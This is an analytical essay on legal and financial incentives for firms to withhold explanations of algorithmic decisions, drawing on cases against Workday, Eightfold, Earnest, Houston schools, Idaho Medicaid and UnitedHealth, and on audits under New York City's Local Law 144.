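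The June ruling also revived a disability claim by Jill Hughes that Lin had previously thrown out. HR Dive reported that she alleged discrimination over asthma and her history of cancer. In her revised complaint, Hughes argued that hiring software could pick up signs of illness such as medical leave. If a letter had cited gaps in her employment, she would have had a specific practice to challenge, and an employer might fear giving that kind of explanation. She instead reached this stage by inferring the practice.

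### What discovery reached

An applicant whose claim survives does not get access to everything. On 29 May 2026, Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler ruled on several document disputes in Mobley's case. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes the results.

The plaintiffs asked for the data from Workday's bias tests. Beeler denied the request because Workday's lawyers had selected the data and used the results to give legal advice, which made the material privileged. Workday had publicly mentioned that it tests for bias, but she held that this did not waive the privilege.

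They also wanted applicant data belonging to Workday's customers. Workday's contracts let it hand over such data under a court order, but Beeler found that they did not give Workday a legal right to demand the data from its customers. She did order Workday to produce the demographic reports it had itself submitted to the federal government. Workday uses the same tools to hire its own staff, so these reports could be relevant to what it knew about possible disparities.

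Discovery is therefore less of a risk to a firm that explains its decisions than the general rule suggests, but the risk is still substantial. Workday was able to withhold its bias tests, but it still had to answer questions about how its features work, argue over documents, disclose some demographic figures and pay its lawyers throughout. A company that tested for ordinary business reasons, without lawyers directing the tests, would have a weaker claim to privilege.

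### Proof that the software scored an applicant

Mobley could point to a rejection that came at 1:50 a.m. to make it plausible that the decision was automated. To stay in the collective action, applicants now need evidence that Workday's AI assessed them, which most rejection letters would not contain.

Under the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Opt-In Plan* (August 2025), each person first listed the employers to which she had applied through Workday. An outside administrator compared her answers with Workday's list of employers that had used its AI features, and she could join the lawsuit if she had applied to one of them. The parties would then seek records from employers to find out whether the AI had recommended her. At the final stage, the plaintiffs would have to prove that it had not.

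In the *Notice of Tentative Ruling* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin accepted that publishing Workday's general customer list might harm the company. Applicants would therefore have to type employers' names from memory instead of choosing them from a menu. Lin proposed that Workday pay the extra processing cost, and her final plan required it to.

Workday had acknowledged in 2025 that it could see which customers had enabled its AI features and that, with a customer's consent, it could look up an applicant's skills-match score. But the customers own the data. The plaintiffs sent demands to some of these employers, who told them to ask Workday. Beeler then declined to make Workday produce the data and encouraged everyone to work out a solution.

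More than 15,000 people have nevertheless joined. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective and to reject the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes the two filings (docket numbers 449 and 450). Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those who joined "there is no evidence" that its AI scored, sorted, ranked or screened them.

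Workday argues more broadly that it sells software and that employers make the decisions. The three disputed features are Candidate Skills Match, a second tool that rates applications against a job, and a third that finds past applicants for recruiters. According to Workday, two different companies built these features using different data, and each customer decides whether and how to use them. Workday also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from discovery did not include it, and gave no opinion on whether the software caused the disparities. In a public statement quoted in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026), Workday said that its software assesses applicants by their qualifications and takes no account of their race, age or disability.

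Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe applications to 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. Applicants reported the same outcomes from both groups, either rejection or no answer. If Workday's count is right, about four-fifths of these employers could not have used the disputed features to reject anyone, and many applicants may have blamed features that the employer had not enabled.

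But the same figures show how little an applicant can learn from a bare rejection. If each letter had said whether AI had assessed the application, applicants to the nearly 500 employers would have known they had no claim over these features, and applicants to the other 112 would have had some of the evidence they now lack. Workday was sued despite the employers' silence, but that silence may help it defeat the group claims. The employers were not defendants, so the benefit went largely to Workday, their supplier.

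These are Workday's arguments, and Lin has not ruled on them. She is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

### When silence itself breaks the law

Mobley has to show that a hidden system disadvantaged people like him. An applicant with a legal right to disclosure may have an easier task, because she can sue over the failure to disclose without having to prove discrimination.

On 20 January 2026, two job applicants, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, whose hiring software screens candidates for large employers. Their lawyers at the non-profit Towards Justice filed the *Class Action Complaint for Violations of the Fair Credit Reporting Act* in a California state court, and also relied on state law. *AI Hiring Tools and Consumer Reports*, a legal briefing, explains their theory. Eightfold allegedly compiled files on applicants and scored their chances of success from 0 to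 5. The plaintiffs say these were consumer reports, like the background reports some employers buy, so applicants had a right to be notified and to dispute errors.

Explaining why she sued, Kistler told the *New York Times* that "they're not giving me any feedback, so I can't address the issue", as quoted in LegalReader's *Job-Seekers Sue Eightfold AI for "Gatekeeping" Resumes* (2026). Her comment is direct evidence that the lack of feedback was part of her complaint, but one plaintiff's comment to a newspaper can't establish how often a lack of feedback provokes lawsuits.

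Eightfold disputes the claims. The case moved to federal court as number 3:26-cv-1768, according to Akin Gump's *AI Hiring Platform Faces FCRA Class Action Over Data Use* (2026). In April Eightfold asked the court to dismiss it. MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026) reports the company's argument that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a consumer reporting agency. Eightfold also says the Act does not cover software that analyses information applicants themselves provide. Bloomberg Government's *Eightfold AI Sued Over 'Hidden' Reports on Job Applicants* (2026) reports the plaintiffs' allegation that Eightfold also gathers data from online sources, including social media. The status of the case since April is unclear.

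The potential damages could affect whether a firm withholds explanations. The Fair Credit Reporting Act allows $100 to $1,000 for each person affected by a wilful violation, without proof of financial loss. For 100,000 applicants, that would be $10 million to $100 million. But a company does not act wilfully if it follows a reasonable reading of an unclear law, and Eightfold could argue that no court had clearly applied the Act to software like its own. If Eightfold wins on the meaning of "consumer reporting agency", applicants will lose this way to sue, and silence about such scores will remain largely lawful wherever no state rule forbids it.

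Lenders have less room to dispute that they owe an explanation. An applicant can sue under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act if a lender fails to give proper reasons for its decision, and can recover her actual losses and up to $10,000 in punitive damages. In a class action, total punitive damages are capped at $500,000 or 1 per cent of the lender's net worth, whichever is lower. This cap makes a class action over inadequate explanations less of a threat to a large lender.

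Regulators can also act. On 10 July 2025 the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest Operations, which uses AI models to assess applications for student loans (*AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender*, 2025). The office's settlement document, *Assurance of Discontinuance*, shows that the case covered refusal notices. Earnest denied breaking the law and settled without admitting the allegations.

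According to the attorney general, when employees refused an application manually, they chose one to three reasons from a drop-down menu. If the actual reason was not on the menu, they picked another. Earnest later used a model to generate the reasons, but it sometimes failed to produce a specific one. An employee then had to work out why the lending model had refused the application, but could not see how the lending model had reached that decision.

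Earnest had allegedly given applicants wrong or vague reasons rather than none, and the attorney general did not accuse it of doing so to conceal anything. A badly designed menu could explain the mistakes she described.

One omission does support the fear that accurate reasons can expose a lender to a lawsuit. Until September 2017, one of Earnest's models took into account the average loan default rate at an applicant's college. The attorney general alleged that this penalised Black and Hispanic applicants more often than white ones. Some versions of the menu left out such educational factors. If a notice had accurately named the college's default rate, a rejected applicant or a lawyer might have recognised it as a proxy feature for race.

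The $2.5 million payment covered all the allegations, including a failure to test the models for disparate impact and a rule that automatically refused applicants without at least a green card. How much of it was for the notices is unknown. Even if the whole amount were for inadequate notices, it might not deter the hypothetical lender in the earlier example. With a 1 per cent chance of being caught, a $2.5 million penalty adds $25,000 a year to the expected cost of not explaining. That brings the total to $125,000, well below the $220,000 its managers expected to spend if they explained.

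Besides making the payment, Earnest must adopt methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models for lending decisions and can check each reason on every refusal notice. It had up to 330 days to review its compliance, correct any problems and send the attorney general a first report, and must then report annually for another three years. Earnest will therefore be paying to provide accurate explanations, and to prove that it does, until about 2029.

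## Explanations that let people test the model

Even a lender or insurer that has never discriminated can have reason to fear explaining its decisions, because someone who learns why its software refused her can ask whether the software was right.

### Four ways to challenge a refusal

In a hypothetical case, a home insurer declines to renew a woman's policy. Its letter cites a poor score for the condition of her roof, which software worked out from an aerial photograph, and two claims for water damage in five years. These reasons give her four ways to challenge the decision, whereas a letter that said only "outside our underwriting criteria" would have given her none.

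She can check the data for errors. The photograph may have been taken before her roof was replaced, or one of the "claims" may have been a phone call about a leak for which the insurer paid nothing. She can show either error using only her own file, and correcting it may end the dispute.

She can ask why a feature should predict the outcome. Suppose one of the water claims belongs to the previous owner. The claim is evidence about the house if his pipes leaked and he never replaced them, but not if his washing machine leaked and he took it with him. The insurer can defend the feature only with figures on how houses with such histories fared later, and it may discover that nobody has ever checked this.

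She can compare herself with someone similar. Her neighbour has an equally old roof and two water claims, but the insurer renewed his policy. Either the letter left out a factor that distinguishes them, or the model treats similar cases differently. She would need details from his file to find out which.

She can also ask how often the model is wrong. Suppose the insurer tried it on 10,000 old policies. The model flagged 1,000 homes as high risks, and 150 of them had a serious leak within a year. Of the other 9,000, only 180 did. A flagged home was therefore 7.5 times as likely to have a serious leak (15 per cent against 2 per cent), which gives the insurer good grounds for using the model. But 850 flagged homes had no serious leak, so a journalist could truthfully write that 85 per cent of the software's warnings were false alarms.

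### From an explanation to the training data

Apart from the check on her own file, each of these challenges calls for information that the letter does not contain. Grant and Wischik (2020), in *Show Us the Data*, argue that in a lawsuit such demands will continue until they reach the data that trained the model. Thomas Grant is an international lawyer and Damon Wischik a computer scientist, both at Cambridge. They write mainly about the GDPR, but they expect the same difficulty wherever the law promises people both explanations and privacy. Their argument has four steps:

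1. The person refused asks for an explanation. If she trusts the organisation, a general account in plain language may satisfy her.
2. If she has gone to court, she probably doesn't trust it, so she demands proof that the explanation is true.
3. A machine-learning model takes its patterns from examples, so its source code cannot supply that proof. Her experts have to examine the examples in detail.
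4. The examples are records about other people, who have privacy rights. A suspicious claimant is unlikely to accept an anonymised or partial copy.

Grant and Wischik conclude that the law cannot deliver both privacy and explanation. They also think that preparing for regulators does little to prepare a company for this kind of dispute. A compliance officer checks in advance whether the whole system looks sound, whereas a judge decides afterwards whether the company gave one claimant a true account of one decision. The company no longer decides what counts as good enough once a judge is involved.

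If they are right, even an honest explanation is risky, because the company may have to defend it with evidence that it cannot lawfully disclose. The company would therefore do better to say as little as the law allows.

The argument is weakest where it moves from needing proof to needing the training data. If the homeowner doubts that her roof score affected the decision, an expert can rerun the model with a better score and see whether the decision changes. The expert can also measure error rates on new cases. Neither test requires the training data, which the homeowner needs only if she claims that the model learned from bad examples, for instance because someone matched photographs to the wrong houses.

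Courts can also limit who sees the data. A judge can appoint an independent expert to examine them and report the conclusions. Under a protective order, the claimant's own lawyers and experts may see confidential material but not pass it on or use it outside the case. Grant and Wischik discuss two similar devices, supervised data rooms and private inspection by the judge. They doubt that these would work, though they accepted in 2020 that both were still untested. One difficulty is that a claimant who distrusts the company must rely on an expert whose work she cannot check.

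The EU's Court of Justice has since adopted something close to private inspection. Its February 2025 ruling on the credit check requires a company that believes an explanation would expose other people's data to give the material to the court or the data protection regulator, which decides how much the applicant may see. A company therefore cannot refuse outright by citing other people's privacy, but the applicant may still receive too little to test the model herself.

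### Scores that teachers could not recompute

From 2011 the Houston school district rated many of its teachers partly on how much their pupils' test scores had improved, compared with the state average. A private company, SAS, calculated the ratings by dividing each teacher's result by its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. In 2012 the district set a goal of keeping no more than 15 per cent of the teachers it rated ineffective.

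Teachers received a general description of the method and a list of the pupils linked to them. SAS treated its algorithms as trade secrets and refused to show them to the teachers or even to the district, which never checked the scores. Teachers and their union sued in 2014. Their expert had far more access to the code than any individual teacher would get and still could not reproduce the scores, according to the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas' *Amended Summary Judgment Opinion* (2017).

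The district had also told teachers that it could not recalculate one person's score separately. It would have to pay for the whole analysis again, and everyone else's score might change. Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith concluded that a teacher could not verify her own score without the data used to calculate all the others. Three years before Grant and Wischik published their argument, a wish to check one score had led to a demand for records about thousands of other people.

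Smith did not order SAS to open its system. He relied on an earlier case in which the government had dismissed two air traffic controllers over drug tests after their urine samples had been destroyed. An appeals court had held that the controllers were entitled to test the samples themselves. If a public employer cannot offer a comparable check, Smith wrote, the remedy is to overturn the policy "while leaving the trade secrets intact".

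He let the teachers pursue that claim and rejected the rest. They had argued that the scores were too poor a measure for their use to be rational, but Smith held that the Constitution allows governments to use blunt tools. One of the teachers' own experts had agreed that the scores were correlated with teachers' effect on test results. Smith never found that Houston's scores were wrong. He let the one claim go ahead because nobody outside SAS could check them.

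The two sides settled later in 2017. *Federal Suit Settlement*, an announcement by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT), reports that the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over scores they could not independently test, and to pay $237,000 towards legal costs. The local union's president said the district had no contractor willing or able to meet that standard. The district had already ended its contract with SAS in 2016. Education Week (2017) counted more than a dozen lawsuits by teachers' unions from around the same time.

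SAS kept its algorithms secret throughout, and its stated reason was trade secrecy. It is unknown whether SAS also worried about what an outside statistician might find. Its customer paid the legal costs and gave up using such scores to dismiss people. A private employer could not have lost in this way, because the constitutional right to due process binds only public bodies. It requires them to follow a fair procedure before taking away someone's job or benefits.

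### A formula that failed inspection

In 2011 Idaho cut the Medicaid support of adults with developmental disabilities who lived at home or in the community. The ACLU of Idaho, the civil liberties group that represents them, says in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state called its reasons for the cuts "trade secrets" and refused to disclose its formula.

The software used a simple formula that started from a fixed sum and added or subtracted an amount for each of a person's characteristics and needs. For one claimant, it started at $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living arrangements. The courts still rejected the state's notices because a reader could not tell from them why her budget had fallen.

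The claimants' lawyers used discovery to question the staff who had built the tool, and they hired experts to study it, as one of the lawyers recounted in an interview with the ACLU. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016) sets out what they found. The state had begun with the records of 3,512 participants and thrown out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. Many of the others had identity numbers that matched nothing in its systems, lacked crucial information or contained impossible figures, including a budget of $24 million for one person. In the end the software could use only 733 records, about a fifth of the total. (Judge Lynn Winmill put the loss at 66 per cent, which roughly fits if one starts counting after the first 1,300.)

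The state replied that 733 records were still a statistically adequate sample and that the average participant spent less than the authorised budget. Winmill answered that so many known errors suggested there were others not yet found, and that an average is weak evidence about the people with the greatest needs. The state's own staff estimated that the tool gave inadequate budgets to between 10 and 15 per cent of participants. While employees still reviewed budgets by hand, they raised 62 per cent of those they reviewed. That figure probably overstates the tool's general error rate, because people are more likely to seek a review when their budget is too low, but it is still hard to reconcile with a reliable tool.

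Winmill held that the tool was so unreliable that it arbitrarily deprived people of benefits, which violated due process. He told the state to work with the claimants' lawyers on a plan to improve the tool and test it regularly.

Jean Christensen, a manager of the programme, testified that the department had always intended to test the tool, but that lawyers had advised it to halt any testing or improvement while the lawsuit continued. The lawyers' reasoning is not public. They may have feared that new results would help the claimants, or that changing the tool would look like an admission. Either way, the lawsuit over disabled people's support led the state to stop checking whether they were getting enough.

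The Idaho case also tests Grant and Wischik's claim about privacy. The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (June 2016) gave people access to budget information, with redactions only where necessary to protect participants' identities or legal privilege. Masking names would have done little harm to the claimants' case, because their best evidence was the number of wrong or missing records, which they could count without knowing whose they were. Masking names would work less well for someone who suspected that a few particular records had made a large machine-learning model go wrong.

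Assessors scored each person with a copyrighted booklet of about 20 pages, and a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars. The publisher, Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, wanted the booklet kept secret. It warned that copying would cause it heavy losses and that people would learn to tailor their answers to the test. The state therefore let participants look at the booklet but not copy it or use it in an appeal. Winmill held that this was unfair because nobody could prove a scoring error without the booklet. He suggested a protective order covering only the pages needed to check the scores. When Idaho later considered another company's tool, a second judge ruled that the state could not keep the tool's manual from participants throughout the process, according to the ACLU of Idaho.

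By March 2016 the state owed the claimants' lawyers $400,234 in fees. In the ACLU of Idaho's view, the state still had no fair replacement in 2024. That year the court appointed a special master, an outside official who works with both sides, to speed up the process.

### A lawsuit that may never reach the code

Elderly patients, and the estates of some who had died, sued the insurer UnitedHealth in November 2023 over a tool called nH Predict. It estimates, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth and its subsidiary naviHealth used the tool in place of doctors to end people's cover.

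UnitedHealth denies this. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) says that only doctors refuse cover and that they do not rely on nH Predict to do so. Nurses and therapists who coordinate care use it to plan discharges and help schedule reviews. They can approve a longer stay but cannot refuse one. No court has decided which account is true.

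No court has found that the tool has a 90 per cent error rate, either. *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) reports that the claim was still circulating on social media as breaking news in September 2026. The plaintiffs based the figure on the share of refusals reversed on appeal. As in Idaho, people who challenge a decision are not typical of everyone who receives one. A reversal also shows that a refusal was wrong, but not that nH Predict caused it.

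In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. The main surviving issue is contractual. UnitedHealth told members in its policy documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software did. To win on that point, they don't have to prove that the software was inaccurate.

This limited what they could demand in discovery. In her *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (9 March 2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the US District Court for the District of Minnesota required UnitedHealth to produce documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers hoped to achieve and whether they designed it to replace doctors' judgement. The company must also disclose how its internal AI Review Board oversaw the tool. But Elkins did not make the company hand over the tool's data,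 rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to a contract claim.

The plaintiffs' reason for not demanding the training data was therefore unrelated to privacy. UnitedHealth did raise privacy when it objected to producing documents from before July 2019. It said they would contain health information about other insurers' members, which it would have to disclose or spend time and money redacting. Elkins ordered it to search back to January 2017 anyway.

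Elkins cited a 2024 report by US Senate investigators, who found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The increase is consistent with the allegations, but it does not show that the extra refusals were wrong. It also does not separate the effect of the tool from that of naviHealth's staff, who started work for UnitedHealth at the same time.

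By February 2026 UnitedHealth had produced more than 5,500 documents, or nearly 55,000 pages. In May the US District Court for the District of Minnesota gave it longer to comply with the March ruling (*Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*, 2026) and moved the plaintiffs' deadline for expert evidence on a class action to 14 September (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026). In August, with the motions for a class action still to come, the two sides were arguing over pricing documents that UnitedHealth files with Medicare, and over a late defence based on the rates it files with regulators. The patients' lawyers say that UnitedHealth tried to make them accept that defence in return for documents (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave*, 2026).

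According to UnitedHealth's filing, a nursing facility gives the patient a notice that her cover is ending, and she gets a detailed explanation only if she appeals. Medicare regulates both documents, so the arrangement is not simply UnitedHealth's choice. But the patient has to decide whether to appeal before she has seen the full case for ending her cover.

### When a firm with a good model stays silent

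People who favour disclosure often reply that a sound model benefits from testing. Strandburg supports this view in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools*, which treats explanation as a check on the people who design decision criteria and argues that inscrutable models make it harder to judge whether the criteria will work for unusual cases. Rejected applicants can supply such cases for free. A homeowner who points out that her new roof is missing from the photograph shows the insurer that its photographs are out of date, a problem that may affect thousands of other policies.

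Validating a model may also help protect its owner in court. In his Houston ruling, Smith discussed a 2016 case in which Tennessee teachers had challenged a similar SAS system. Nobody disputed that SAS's algorithms had been validated, and the teachers lost. The legal standard was lenient, though, so the case only modestly supports this idea.

Even a good model makes mistakes that look bad individually. The hypothetical insurer's model is useful, but each of the 850 homeowners whose roofs and pipes didn't leak could later say it had been wrong about her. The insurer can defend the model by comparing leak rates across 10,000 policies, but that comparison is harder to explain to a jury or a newspaper than a single house that didn't leak.

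Answering a challenge costs money whether or not the customer is right. Suppose the insurer refuses 1,000 homes a year, and its explanations lead to 50 challenges that cost $1,500 each to investigate, or $75,000 in total. If ten of the challenges uncover real mistakes, and each restored policy earns $300 a year, the insurer gets back $3,000 a year. A better model would make fewer mistakes, but the number of challenges, and therefore most of the cost, might hardly change, because homeowners can't tell in advance whether their refusal was a mistake. The incentive to stay silent is stronger if the firm has to rerun its whole analysis to correct one score, as Houston's school district said it would have to.

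Explanations also reduce a firm's freedom to decide differently next time. Once the insurer has told one customer that it refused her because of two water claims, it will struggle to justify keeping a more profitable customer who has made three. UnitedHealth's lawyers are now defending a sentence in its policy documents about who makes decisions, and a vaguer description of the process would have given members less to enforce. Firms use this freedom to favour profitable customers, but an underwriter also needs it to overrule the model when she can see that the photograph shows the wrong roof.

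## Explanations and audits that reveal discrimination or biased data

An insurer can correct one wrong roof score for one customer. A model that regularly scores women or ethnic minorities lower is a bigger problem, because anything that reveals the pattern to one rejected person is evidence that all the others can use.

In October 2018 Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the project, that Amazon engineers had begun in 2014 to build programs that gave job applicants one to five stars. They trained the programs on ten years of CVs, most of them from men. By 2015 they had realised that the software treated women applying for technical jobs unfairly. It marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made the programs ignore those terms but could not be sure that other terms wouldn't have the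 same effect, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said its recruiters had never used the tool to evaluate candidates. Amazon had no duty to announce a failed experiment, so its silence before the Reuters report is weak evidence that it wanted to hide anything.

### What disclosure can reveal

If Amazon had used the tool and explained its decisions, a rejection letter might have given "women's chess club captain" as a reason. Any reader would have recognised the phrase as a proxy feature for sex. Most proxy features are less obvious. An applicant told that Earnest had used her college's default rate could not have objected without knowing how those rates vary with the ethnic mix of colleges.

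Training data can reveal further problems. The *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights, Fair Competition, Consumer Protection* (2024), which the Justice Department and other US agencies issued under the previous administration, warns about datasets that represent some groups poorly, contain errors or incorporate historical bias. Historical bias is hard to find by checking records, since every record may be accurate. If a firm promoted 20 per cent of its male analysts and 10 per cent of its equally able female analysts over a decade, a model trained on those records to predict promotion would rate women, or people whose CVs resemble women's, as poorer prospects.

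Someone can compare outcomes between groups knowing only how many people from each group applied and how many were accepted, without seeing the features or the training data.

### Impact ratios and the four-fifths guideline

Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and the software passes 50 of the men and 35 of the women. The selection rates are 0.50 and 0.35. The impact ratio for women is their rate divided by the rate of the most-selected group:

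> 0.35 ÷ 0.50 = 0.70

Under guidelines from 1978, US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law, has called this "merely a rule of thumb" (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, *Auditing the Audits*, 2025). The lender in the first section, which approved 80 per cent of white applicants and 55 per cent of Black applicants, would have a ratio of 0.69, though the guidelines were written for employment, not credit.

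A ratio of 0.70 doesn't prove discrimination. If the software favoured neither sex, chance would still produce a gap that large about one time in 25. If only 20 men and 20 women had applied, and ten men and seven women had got through, the ratio would also be 0.70, but chance would produce such a gap about two times in five. Even when chance is an unlikely explanation, the employer can defend the tool as job-related and necessary.

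A ratio above 0.80 doesn't rule out discrimination either. If 10,000 men and 10,000 women apply, selection rates of 50 and 42 per cent give a ratio of 0.84. But 800 fewer women than men are selected, a difference that chance could not plausibly explain.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144, passed in 2021 and enforced from 5 July 2023, requires some employers to publish these ratios. Employers may use an automated tool to screen people for a job or promotion in the city only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The auditor calculates impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The law does not require ratios for age or disability.

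The employer must put a summary of the audit on its website. The summary includes the date of the audit, the source of the data, the selection rates and ratios, and the number of people whose sex or ethnicity is unknown, according to *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a guide from the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law. At least ten business days before using the tool, the employer must also tell candidates living in the city that it will use the tool and what characteristics the tool will assess.

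Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer could publish a ratio of 0.30, keep using the tool and still comply. But the department warns that federal, state and city discrimination laws still apply. There is also no safe harbour, so publishing an honest audit does not protect an employer from liability under those laws. Publication may therefore give future claimants a statistic that they could otherwise get only through discovery.

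The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the department's rules, a tool qualifies if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives an interview the same weight as the tool's output could therefore avoid the audit requirement, even if another employer using identical software would need an audit. In *Auditing Work*, Groves and colleagues (2024) read the public comments on the draft rules and found that software vendors had pressed for narrower definitions. Civil society groups had warned that the "substantially assist" test would let employers declare themselves exempt.

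### 391 employers and 18 audits

In autumn 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to 30 minutes on each. Wright and colleagues (2024) report in *Null Compliance* that 18 of the employers had posted an audit, 13 had posted a notice to candidates, and 11 had posted both.

The 373 employers with no audit on their websites did not necessarily break the law. Some may not use such a tool, may never have heard of the law, or may have decided that their tool falls outside it. Others may still be looking for an auditor, or may have an audit that they consider too risky to publish. Some may have posted the documents where applicants won't find them, or sent their notices by email or post. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Outsiders can count only the employers that comply, because only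 the employer knows whether it owed an audit.

The researchers also wrote to employers. Of the 26 that replied, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One of the other three said it used such tools elsewhere but had chosen not to use them for New York jobs. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers had given up the tools, even though the city was not enforcing the law. These employers were avoiding the duty to disclose by giving up automated decisions, which left them with none to explain.

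Some employers may have thought themselves exempt for a poor reason. Ben Fichter, co-founder of a firm that audits such software, said in an interview quoted in NYSSCPA's *New York City's Law for Disclosure of AI in Hiring Falls Short* (2024) that many argued their tool did not entirely replace human decisions. That alone does not exempt them, because the law also covers tools that substantially assist people in making decisions. But an employer can make this mistake honestly, so a missing audit does not show whether the employer misunderstood the law or deliberately evaded it.

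Gerchick and colleagues later did a longer search, lasting about 18 months, that also included audits posted by vendors. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits. These covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. An industry report had found that more than 98 per cent of those companies use software to track applicants, but much of that software may fall outside the law, so the gap between the two percentages doesn't measure how many companies broke it.

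### Audits that employers paid for and did not post

The best evidence that some employers hid audit results comes from auditors. Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 experts and practitioners in the second half of 2023. Wright and colleagues, who describe those interviews as a companion study, report that several auditors had clients who paid for an audit of a tool covered by the law and then declined to post the results. People in the industry also said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below the four-fifths guideline.

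These people knew directly how their clients behaved, but they did not name the clients, and nobody has counted the cases. Firms that sell audits also benefit from the belief that tools need auditing. The account establishes that some employers withheld audits, but not how common this was or why each employer did it.

Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to risk a fine rather than publish evidence for a discrimination claim. The published results fit this account. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios they collected were below 0.80, though they acknowledge that they can only speculate about why the ratios are so high. One employer had removed an audit with low ratios from its website before the study began and did not answer when the researchers asked about it, but it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

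Gerchick and colleagues found that 53 per cent of audits in their larger collection had at least one ratio below 0.80. This is compatible with the earlier study's figure of 2.3 per cent, which is a share of ratios, not audits. The 13 distinct reports in the earlier study contained about 30 ratios each. If 2.3 per cent of ratios are low and scattered at random, about half of such reports will include at least one. Many employers therefore published a ratio below 0.80, so it is unlikely that employers hid every unfavourable audit, though they may have hidden the worst.

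### How a biased tool can get a good result

The rules allow several calculations that can make a biased tool look fair, so an employer worried about its audit may not need to hide it.

An audit can combine different jobs. Suppose an employer uses one tool to recruit for two roles:

| | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
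| Marketing | 30 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Both together | 80 of 200 | 80 of 200 | 1.00 |

The combined figure hides a large disparity in each role. A Stanford study found that hiring tools can pass bias audits while discriminating by race and role (described in Dunham, 2026, *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair*). The city also lets employers combine their data with that of other firms using the same tool. Gerchick and colleagues often could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the audit.

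For tools that score applicants, the auditor counts how many in each group score above the median. Suppose 52 of 100 men and 48 of 100 women do so, a ratio of 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.43. The published figure of 0.92 would be correct, but it would be based on a cut-off that the employer never used.

An auditor may use invented "test data" when there are too few real records. Gerchick and colleagues found that 16 per cent of audit reports relied on test data. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number function. Such scores are about the same on average for every group, whatever the actual software does.

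Missing information can hide disparities too. In 83 per cent of the audits, some applicants evaluated by the tool had not given their race or sex. Suppose an audit finds that 40 of 100 women passed and half the men did, so the ratio of the women's pass rate to the men's is 0.80. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If all 50 were women who failed, the women's pass rate would be 40 out of 150 and the ratio 0.53. If they were all women who passed, the figures would be 90 out of 150 and 1.20. Using this method, Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70 per cent of the ratios they could test might really be below 0.80. They accept that the extreme assumption is unrealistic. If the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as everyone else, the share would fall to 28 per cent.

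One auditor told Groves and colleagues that anyone acting in bad faith could easily pick the rows of a client's data that would give "stellar results". The auditor would not do this, but an employer could look for one who would. Publishing a weak audit is safer for the employer than publishing none, because it meets the city's requirement and gives claimants little evidence to use.

### How the city enforced the law

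The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), by the law firm DLA Piper, reports that the Comptroller called this enforcement "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. When the Comptroller's staff telephoned the city's helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached the right department. That department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies.

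Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department took those 32 companies from published research, and that all of them had posted audits. The city's review therefore left out employers that had posted nothing. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so has an interest in stricter enforcement.

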